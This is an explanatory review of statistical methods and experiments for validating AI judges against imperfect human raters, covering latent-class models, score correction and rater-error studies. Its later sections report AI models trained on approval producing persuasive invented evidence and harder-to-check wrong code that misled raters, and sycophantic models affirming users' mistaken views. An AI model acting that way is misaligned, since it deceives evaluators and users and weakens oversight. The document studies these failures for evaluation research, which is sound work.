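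The method does show whether the judge or the rater is more accurate overall, and by how many points, because the identity above uses only disagreements. The FDA draft accepts that a perfect resolving test shows which is more accurate, but says that it cannot show by how much, which is too pessimistic for overall accuracy. The judge leads by 12 − 2 = 10 points whether the scores are 98 and 88 or 90 and 80. The method cannot show the ratio of their errors, however. If the scores are 90 and 80, the rater makes twice as many errors as the judge (20 against 10), but after resolution it seems to make six times as many (12 against 2). Sensitivity and specificity also remain unknown, because calculating them requires the number of items that truly belong to each class.

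All of this assumes that the expert is always right. According to the draft, an imperfect resolver gives no useful information about performance, and neither does repeating one of the original tests. Asking another crowd rater to settle disagreements about confident answers is close to repeating a test, because if tone misled the first rater, it will often mislead the second.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

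The FDA draft recommends applying the perfect standard to all the disagreements and to a random sample of the agreements. In the table above, 8 of the 86 agreements (9.3%) are wrong, so even a modest sample would probably include at least one of them.

A study with ten times as many items might have 140 disagreements and 860 agreements. An expert reviews all the disagreements and 400 randomly chosen agreements, and finds that 37 of the 400 are wrong. Applying that rate to all 860 gives about 80 shared errors, or 8% of the items. Subtracting these from the inflated 98% gives the judge's true accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 92%. A sample of 100 agreements with 9 errors would give an interval of about 84% to 94%. If the expert found no errors among 100 agreements, up to about 3% of the agreements could still plausibly be wrong.

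This takes much more work than resolving disagreements alone, because the expert has to review 540 of the 1,000 items instead of 140. According to the draft, the required sample may sometimes be so large that it is simpler to apply the standard to every item.

The sample must be random, or the researcher must know how it departs from randomness and adjust for that. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that labelled whether AI systems made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. The scorer matched the reference labels on 80% of 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, and on 92% of 288 responses balanced across systems and prompts. The reference labels came from another language model, so neither figure measures accuracy against the truth. But the gap shows how much the choice of items can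 affect the agreement rate. A sample of difficult cases is useful for finding errors, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Experts are expensive, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. If earlier research has established the raters' accuracy and the errors are independent, a researcher can solve the agreement formula for the judge:

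j = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

With 74% agreement and 80% rater accuracy, the formula gives the correct judge accuracy, (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 90%. For the table with shared errors, where agreement is 86%, it gives an impossible 110%. An accuracy above 100% shows that the formula's assumption of independent errors is false here, but a smaller overlap in errors would produce a plausible number that was still too high.

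**Latent-class models** estimate everyone's accuracy at once, including the raters'. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) list them, alongside discrepant analysis, among the approaches medical researchers use when no error-free test exists. The true label is the latent, or hidden, class. The researcher sees only what each rater or test reported, and looks for the accuracies and true labels that would best explain those reports.

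The best-known version for raters is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It gives each rater a separate probability of reporting each label for each possible true label. One rater may miss many harmful replies but rarely flag a harmless one, for example. Fitting usually starts from a guess about the true labels, such as the majority vote on each item. A program estimates each rater's error rates against those guesses, then uses the error rates to update the guesses:

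P(true label is k, given all reports) ∝ (share of items with true label k) × (product over raters of the probability of each report if k is true)

The model repeats the two steps until the numbers settle, which gives accurate raters more influence. On a two-way label, a rater who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time shift them by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the first rater disagrees with the other two, the model gives the first rater's label the higher probability.

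The Hui–Walter method, published a year later, needs only two tests, but it requires two groups of patients. Each test has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and each group has an unknown share of sick people, which makes six unknowns. The results of two tests in one group form a table of four cells that must add up to the group's total, so each group supplies three independent numbers and two groups supply the six needed. A researcher could apply this to a judge and a rater who both mark answers as correct or incorrect, using answers from a strong AI system and a weak one. The two systems would have to differ in how often they are correct, and the judge and the rater would each have to be equally accurate on both systems' answers. Equal accuracy is doubtful, because a stronger system's mistakes may be harder to spot.

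Both methods assume that the sources' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. They also assume that the sources are generally better than chance. Without the second assumption, a solution that swaps all the true labels and treats good raters as bad ones fits the data equally well.

To see how the estimates work, and how they fail, take three sources, a judge and two raters, each equally accurate on both labels. Define a source's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect source an edge of 1. With independent errors, the agreement formula becomes

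2 × agreement − 1 = (first source's edge) × (second source's edge)

The judge and two raters form three pairs, so their agreement rates give three equations for three unknown edges. If the judge is 90% accurate and each rater is 80% accurate, the judge agrees with each rater 74% of the time and the raters agree with each other 68% of the time. The judge's edge is then √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.8, which correctly gives an accuracy of 90% without using any gold labels.

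Now let the same answers mislead both raters, so that they share errors while the judge's errors remain independent. Everyone's true accuracy stays the same, and so does the judge's agreement with each rater. Only the agreement between the raters rises:

| Agreement between raters | Estimated judge accuracy (true value 90%) | Estimated rater accuracy (true value 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 90% | 80% |
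| 90% (many shared errors) | 77% | 95% |
| 100% (all errors shared) | 74% | 100% |

The model treats the raters' shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. In the last row, it estimates that the raters are perfect and attributes every disagreement to an error by the judge. The researcher could not detect this problem from the three agreement rates, because three edges can always fit them exactly. Adding more crowd raters who make the same mistakes would strengthen the wrong conclusion. If the researcher instead added judges with a common weakness, the estimates would tend to favour the judges.

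Additional sources can help if they make different kinds of errors. With enough sources, a researcher can also include shared errors in the statistical model, but must then decide which sources share errors and how. In medicine, *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* used latent-class analysis on results from 603 patients to avoid relying on the study's own classification of disagreements. That method still requires researchers to consider whether the tests' errors are related. According to the FDA draft, assuming independence may be inappropriate when a new test measures the same substance as the old one, or a closely related one. The assumption may be similarly inappropriate when judges and raters both respond to fluent, confident writing.

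### Correcting a judge's scores

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know what share of a system's answers are correct, not which individual verdicts are right. The researcher can estimate that share using a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as the judge's error rates are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

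Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (how often it approves a correct answer) and q₀ its specificity (how often it rejects an incorrect one). The share of answers that the judge approves, p, includes correct answers it recognises and incorrect ones it lets through:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7). If half of a system's answers are correct, this judge approves 45% + 15% = 60% of all its answers, and the formula converts that 60% back to the true 50%. Without the correction, the judge overrates any system that is correct less than 75% of the time and underrates any system above that level.

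To estimate q₁ and q₀, the researcher needs a calibration set, a sample of answers with both a judge's verdict and a true label. The size of this set limits how precise the result can be, however many other answers the judge scores. If the judge in the example approves 30% of a system's answers, the researcher needs about 200 calibration items to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

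Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated how often each of six models won its comparisons, using 10% of the pairs for calibration and the rest for testing, over 100 random splits. The correction moved the average bias towards zero for all six models, and the confidence intervals contained the target value 95% to 99% of the time. The target was the share of votes each model received, and Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. That is reasonable for predicting votes, but if the aim is to measure accuracy, the correction can remove the verdicts on which the judge was right and the raters were wrong.

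Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly, and a perfect judge therefore approves 60% of its answers. Human raters also approve every correct answer, but they approve 30% of the incorrect ones too because these sound confident, so their total approval rate is 60 + 12 = 72%.

A researcher now calibrates the judge on the raters' labels. The judge approves only 60 of every 72 answers that raters approve, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.83. It rejects everything they reject, so its estimated specificity is 1. The corrected score is

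θ = (0.60 + 1 − 1) / (1 + 0.83 − 1) ≈ 0.72

The correction has replaced the correct score with the raters' score. When the calibration set is representative, the formula always returns the share of answers that the raters would have approved. Calibrating on gold labels would have given a sensitivity and specificity of 1 and left the score at 60%.

Rater error can also undermine one of the method's main advantages. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when a new system has a different share of correct answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But these may change when the raters' labels are the standard. If a second system is correct 40% of the time and raters again approve 30% of its errors, they approve 58% of its answers. The perfect judge approves 40%, and the correction based on the first system raises this to 48%, which matches neither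 the true rate nor the raters' rate. The judge's sensitivity, measured against the raters, has fallen from 0.83 to 0.69 because a larger share of the answers they approve is wrong.

A judge's real error rates can change between settings too. In Crayton's study, the scorer's rate of wrongly flagging responses ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt given to the AI system, although some of that spread may be chance. One form of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels. In another comparison, Crayton corrected for each prompt separately, but with only 48 calibration responses per prompt, the confidence interval for the corrected difference ran from −15 to +20 points.

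### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test that gives researchers a yes-or-no answer about whether a language model can replace human raters. The test requires at least three human annotators and a sample of 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues assume that gold labels are unavailable and use the annotators' collective answers instead.

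The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it compares the judge's label and the excluded annotator's label with the labels from everyone else. Whichever matches more of them wins the item, and a tie counts for both. The judge's advantage probability, ρᶠ, is the share of items that it wins or ties, and the annotator's, ρʰ, is the share that the annotator wins or ties. The judge beats that annotator if the data show, at a chosen level of statistical significance, that

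ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the allowance ε lets the judge win even if it does slightly worse. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, with a statistical adjustment for multiple comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed.

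This improves on an arbitrary threshold for agreement because it tests whether the judge represents the group better than another member would. If errors are independent, the result is also evidence about accuracy. Suppose three crowd raters are each right 80% of the time on two-way labels. A perfect judge wins or ties against an excluded rater on about 99% of items, while the rater wins or ties on about 87%, so the judge passes easily if there are enough items.

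Now suppose the three raters are still right 80% of the time but make all their mistakes together. On the drug question, all three choose the overdose. Whichever rater the test leaves out, the other two also chose the overdose, so a judge that picks the correct dose loses. The perfect judge ties on the 80% of items the raters get right and loses on the other 20%. Its advantage probability is 80%, compared with 100% for each rater, so it fails unless ε is comfortably above 0.2. A judge that copies the raters ties on every item and passes with any positive ε.

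When the annotators are crowd raters, passing therefore means that the judge can stand in for another crowd rater, at a quality the researcher has decided is worth the saving. If the ratings were good enough for the purpose, the judge's labels probably are too. Passing does not show that the ratings or the labels are correct. A judge can fail because it is poor or because it avoids mistakes that the crowd shares, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

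A pass is more informative when the annotators have relevant training, because their collective answer is a better substitute for a gold label. Calderon and colleagues also propose versions of the test that compare the judge with a single expert or account for each annotator's quality. For the drug question, the expert could be a pharmacist, and a judge would then no longer lose for rejecting the overdose.

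## Experiments that test human raters against known answers

The most direct way to measure rater error is to give people items with known answers and count how often they rate them wrongly. An experimenter can also change one feature of the text being rated, such as its tone, and see whether the ratings change. Researchers have tested raters in these ways on confident writing, flattery and errors that take effort to find. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used AI systems much weaker than current ones, so their error rates apply to people reading text from that period.

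### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to write some responses assertively, as if they knew the topic very well, and others cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowd raters, who could not see these instructions, then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The raters were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The experiment covered 1,500 responses, including some in deliberately simple or complex language. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

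The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone | Marked by crowd raters | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters' error reports ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers' reports. Crowd raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Inconsistency errors, where a response misstates something in the request, followed a similar pattern. Crowd raters marked 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of assertive ones as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 14.6% and 19.3%. The raters could see the request on the screen, so a lack of outside knowledge can't explain these misses.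 Complex language did not have the same effect as an assertive tone.

The 300 responses covered five kinds of instruction, or about 60 each, so the researchers' 24.6% is only about 14 responses and their 12.5% about 6. These numbers are too small to be sure that assertive responses contained more errors than cautious ones. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. However, the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A cleaner test would present the same claims in both tones, for example by stating the same wrong dose once confidently and once hesitantly.

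In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to look for ten kinds of error in 900 responses and another group to score the same responses overall from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, even though the first group had noticed them. So a rater may miss an error or give it little weight, and a single overall score does not show which.

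Scoring each criterion separately doesn't fully solve this problem. The researchers included some responses that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored these responses lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first, which then influences their answers to the specific questions. If so, a confident tone could raise both a response's accuracy rating and its overall rating, and people could mistake the agreement between the two for confirmation.

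### Flattering answers

Telling users that their mistaken beliefs are correct is one form of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph supporting the belief and another refuting it. Five crowd raters then chose the better paragraph in each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. Raters usually preferred the correct paragraph, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the AI model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

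The experiment made the raters' task difficult. The model that wrote the false paragraphs was told to deceive people subtly, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked the best of 4,096 attempts. Raters were not allowed to look anything up. The results therefore concern unusually persuasive falsehoods, judged by people who had to rely on what they already knew.

The gold labels for the hardest items are also questionable. One of the researchers checked the model-generated misconceptions using web searches and GPT-4, and the paper warns that some of them may be true. The hardest group includes the claims that we are living through an epidemic of sleep loss and that processed food has made human diets worse. A well-informed person could defend either claim. Some of the apparent decline in rater accuracy may therefore come from errors in the gold labels.

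The preference model used to train Claude 2, an automatic scorer, had trouble with the same material. It scored the false paragraph above the full correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correct response was a curt sentence such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false paragraph higher 95% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues' raters judged replies to someone else, so the replies weren't flattering the raters themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people in the user's position. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being the user in a dilemma based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum voters had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read either a reply that supported the user's actions or one that agreed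 with the voters. In another experiment, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, a difference of 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined conflicts and 0.46 for the real ones. After the live conversations, participants who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other model.

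Because participants were randomly assigned to models, the experiments are good evidence that sycophancy itself raised the ratings. It is harder to say whether the higher ratings were errors. The forum's verdict is the opinion of strangers, and nobody voted on the participants' own conflicts, which the researchers chose to be ambiguous. A person asked about quality may also reasonably count feeling supported as part of it. Researchers could better test participants' informed judgment by telling them that the model was built to agree with them and then asking for a second rating.

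Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas raters in validation studies usually compare two. We can't infer from an average difference of half a point how many people would choose the sycophantic reply if they saw both. A language-model judge might not correct raters who chose it. The 11 AI models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where forum voters had not.

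The best recent evidence on side-by-side comparisons comes from existing votes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three collections of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

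| Collection and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, website visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Most of the overall differences are small, and in all three collections both responses most often agreed with the user equally. Preferring agreement is not an error when the user's claim is valid. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena. Visitors there vote on replies to their own questions, so this fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people like being told they are right. But the three collections also differ in their questions, instructions and raters, any of which could have contributed.

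These comparisons are observational, so a more agreeable response may also have been better written. The language model used for grading could also make mistakes, although it matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The overall direction of the results was the same with two other graders.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using a statistical model that included 23 features of the responses. Even with truthfulness as a separate feature, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Both analyses suggest that recruited raters lean slightly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that much of this leaning appears where agreeing with the user is warranted,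 so a judge's disagreement with raters about a flattering reply doesn't necessarily mean that the flattery misled them.

### Errors that take effort to find

Wen and colleagues tested whether raters can find errors in long or technical material. In the reading task, each question about a passage came with an AI-written argument for one of the two answers. The wrong answer was the one that earlier respondents had chosen most often. The students who assessed programs could run them and write their own tests. All raters reported how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted confidence above 50% as approval.

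The raters assessed outputs from the same AI model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on people's assessments of arguments about similar questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Each comparison used 250 questions.

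| Task and reward | Rater errors before training | Rater errors after training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the items that the AI model got wrong both before and after training. Training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

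About half of the AI model's answers in the reading task were correct, so a reader who guessed or approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. Readers did only slightly better than that before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, and worse than that afterward. Random mistakes alone would not make readers do worse than guessing, so the model's arguments were probably leading them to the wrong answer. The scoring complicates this inference a little, because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. Some of the errors were therefore cases in which a reader doubted a correct answer without preferring the wrong one.

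Error rates went up for 71% of readers with the first reward, 76% with the second, and 90% of the students, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. It was not due to a lack of effort either, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or contained invented evidence that made no sense. After training, the evidence was still often invented, but it was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The incorrect programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students usually looked for. One incorrect program passed all four tests that a student wrote for it, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8%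 of the full set of tests.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong outputs increased much less.

### The dispute over what caused the rise

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran part of the training with the original code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report two serious problems with the reading task.

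During training, the software cut off most of each story before the model received it. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it found that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Any argument that sounded plausible could get a high score.

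With these problems in place, the three researchers reproduced the original pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then used a newer AI model, gave the full story to both models, and had the AI model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (An appendix describes the rise in the repaired version as 36% to 70%.)

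In a further test, the critics kept the newer model and the other changes but left the text missing, as it was in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer well, but it does not fully explain the original result, even though the critics attribute that result entirely to it in their summary.

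According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate AI outputs also work with incomplete information. Their first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions these restrictions. The claim that the paper never mentions them is slightly too strong, since a table in its appendix lists what the reward model received and omits the story, though a reader could easily miss this.

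The reply has some merit, because nobody can read a long story carefully in three minutes. But even a hurried reader can search the story for a quotation, which the reward model could not do because it did not have the story. The training therefore favoured persuasion over accuracy more strongly than hurried human ratings would have.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the rise in rater errors, but it weakens the evidence about the raters themselves much less. They had the full story on their screens and were still wrong about 41% to 43% of the time before the AI model had received any reward. The later increase is still informative because more persuasive arguments led to more mistakes, regardless of how the AI model came to produce those arguments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval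 can create an incentive to mislead. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the problem descriptions in its training data were cut off.

### Time, pay and the choice of items

A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Wen and colleagues' readers had only three minutes, so they had to skim or search, and their error rate of over 40% would probably fall if they had longer. That rate may still be realistic for much of the data that developers use, since the researchers note that crowdsourced raters often spend only about a minute on an evaluation.

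Paying raters more for correct verdicts did not prevent the errors. Student raters earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. The scheme was also designed to discourage "not sure" answers, which may have led some raters to approve outputs they doubted. Hosking and colleagues paid a fixed 60 pence for each pair of responses that a rater checked for errors, which came to a median of over £13 an hour. A fixed fee gives raters a reason to work quickly rather than spend time looking up facts.

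Wen and colleagues also screened their raters. They hired 45 readers and kept 35, removing those with very low accuracy. They kept 10 of 20 programmers after removing people who cheated or were careless. Unscreened raters would probably have made more mistakes under the same conditions.

The choice of items limits the results more than time or pay does. Sharma and colleagues used the most persuasive of thousands of false paragraphs, and Wen and colleagues paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Researchers choose difficult items because easy ones reveal little about how raters fail, but the resulting error rates are a poor guide to an ordinary validation study. Suppose that 10 of 100 items are as hard as the reading questions, and that raters get 42% of those wrong but only 2% of the other 90. They would make about 6 errors, about 4 of them on the hard items. A perfect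 judge would disagree with the raters on those 6 items, so disagreements can be mostly rater errors even when raters are right 94% of the time.

Raters might also do better with help. In a 2024 study, OpenAI explored using a language model called CriticGPT to critique code so that people would notice more bugs. Such methods need testing on correct programs as well as faulty ones, because a critique that describes a nonexistent bug could persuade a rater to reject good code. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting raters hasn't tested whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors.

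## Comparisons with expert labels

For most questions that judges handle, such as how empathic a reply is or whether a comment is hostile to immigrants, nobody knows the answer in advance. Researchers therefore often use expert labels as the standard. Experts, crowd raters and a model label the same items, and the researchers measure how closely the crowd and the model each match the experts.

When the judge and the crowd disagree on a binary label, the experts side more often with whichever of the two agrees with them more overall. Because the experts label every item, their labels can also reveal errors that the judge and the crowd share.

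### Empathy in conversations

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections. Each collection has its own rating framework, a list of questions with a scale for answering them:

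- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME has three, on whether the reply expresses warmth, explores the person's experiences and communicates an understanding of them.
- Perceived Empathy has nine. Six ask how far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen.
- Lend an Ear has six, including whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, gave unsolicited advice or dismissed their emotions.

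Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two are senior communications professors, one who has published on social support and one who has run hundreds of empathy workshops. The third, a junior scholar, trained with the workshop leader. Each conversation's crowd score was the average of ratings from one to 11 people. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt included guidance the researchers wrote on empathic communication and three examples scored by the experts.

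Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Across the 21 questions, the median was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the figures for the individual questions support 0.33.) The medians hide large differences between questions:

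| Question about the reply | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Did it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Was it relevant? | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

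The model was closer to the experts than the crowd was on every question except warmth, relevance and fluency. Neither the model nor the crowd was good at recognising dismissive replies, which is a serious weakness in a judge meant to catch harmful responses to people in distress.

The medians of 0.58 and 0.60 measure different things. The first compares one expert with another, while the second compares the model with the median of all three experts, which is steadier because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the experts' deviations are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a fourth expert of the same quality would reach about 0.66 against that median. The model's 0.60 is therefore a little below expert level, although it is higher than 0.58. Northwestern University's summary, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), likewise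 describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts.

### Did the crowd make mistakes?

The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd raters give supporters credit for good intentions, while experts look at what the supporters wrote.

If one group scores more generously than another, the weighted kappa between them falls even when both rank the conversations identically. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the crowd scores every conversation one point higher than the experts do. The kappa is then 0.67 instead of 1. Lowering it to 0.33 would take a two-point shift, which is large on a five-point scale, so the crowd probably also disagreed with the experts about which replies were better.

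Whether those disagreements were errors depends on the question. Some questions are about things anyone can find in the text, such as whether the supporter asked the other person to say more. Crowd raters who report such a request when the conversation contains none are wrong, and the experts' high agreement on this question suggests that it has a fairly clear answer. Even after up to an hour of training, EPITOME's crowd raters reached an agreement of only 0.51 with the experts on whether a reply explored the person's experiences, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of experts.

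Other cases are closer to a difference in interpretation. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of the crowd raters, one called it dismissive, one said it validated the person's emotions, one said it encouraged elaboration and one said it showed understanding. The remark contains no question, so the claim that it encouraged elaboration is hard to defend. But some people find it comforting to hear that others feel the same way.

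To answer the six Perceived Empathy questions about feelings, raters must predict a particular person's reaction. The researchers could check these predictions because the people who had shared their problems had also rated the replies. The crowd's scores agreed with these people's own ratings at a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts' scores. A person's own answer is better evidence than a professor's of whether a reply would make them feel understood. By that standard, the crowd did better than the experts, and a judge that copies the experts' scores may copy their mistakes.

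Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation. The people who shared their problems mostly used the top of the scale, perhaps out of politeness, and the crowd also gave high scores. Two groups that both give high scores will agree more on a weighted kappa even if they like different replies. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the low agreement between the crowd and the experts on these six questions (0.14 to 0.20) is weak evidence of crowd error.

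### Translation and political texts

Researchers in machine translation met a similar problem before language-model judges were common. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark specific errors in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition, in two language pairs. The translators could see the whole document. Their ratings ranked the systems substantially differently from crowd ratings, and the translators clearly preferred human translations to machine output. Some automatic metrics also outperformed the crowd workers.

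The translators also used a different rating method from the crowd, so we can't tell how much of the change came from their training. Still, there is reason to expect the crowd's disadvantage to grow as translation systems improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd evaluation used older systems, and that their findings might not carry over to better ones. Crowd raters can easily spot a garbled sentence but may miss a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

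Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people and models on classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes or contains moral rhetoric. For each study, 13 models and three human coders labelled the same 100 texts using the same written rules, called a codebook. The coders were the authors, doctoral students trained in political science but not specialists in all 14 topics. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study.

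All but the oldest model agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and these 12 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28 and the 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers agreed with the coders much less than the models did.

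For two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy, five specialists with relevant doctorates also labelled 20 texts per study. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they were most divided.

| Pairs giving the same label | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models were divided |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Specialist and model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
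| Specialist and one of the three coders | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Specialist and crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |

Sorting the texts this way favours the models in the middle column, because a text that several models get wrong is likely to be left out. But the three coders had no such advantage and matched the specialists just as well, so the crowd workers seem to have made many mistakes on texts that attentive people find easy.

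Those mistakes were probably mostly random. Two crowd workers agreed on only 60% of the easy texts, and they would have agreed more often if a common misreading had caused the errors. A majority vote of the roughly 11 crowd workers on each task would therefore have removed many of these mistakes, so some of the crowd's apparent disadvantage comes from scoring workers individually. In the empathy study, by contrast, averaging the crowd's scores did not close the gap with the experts, which suggests systematic differences.

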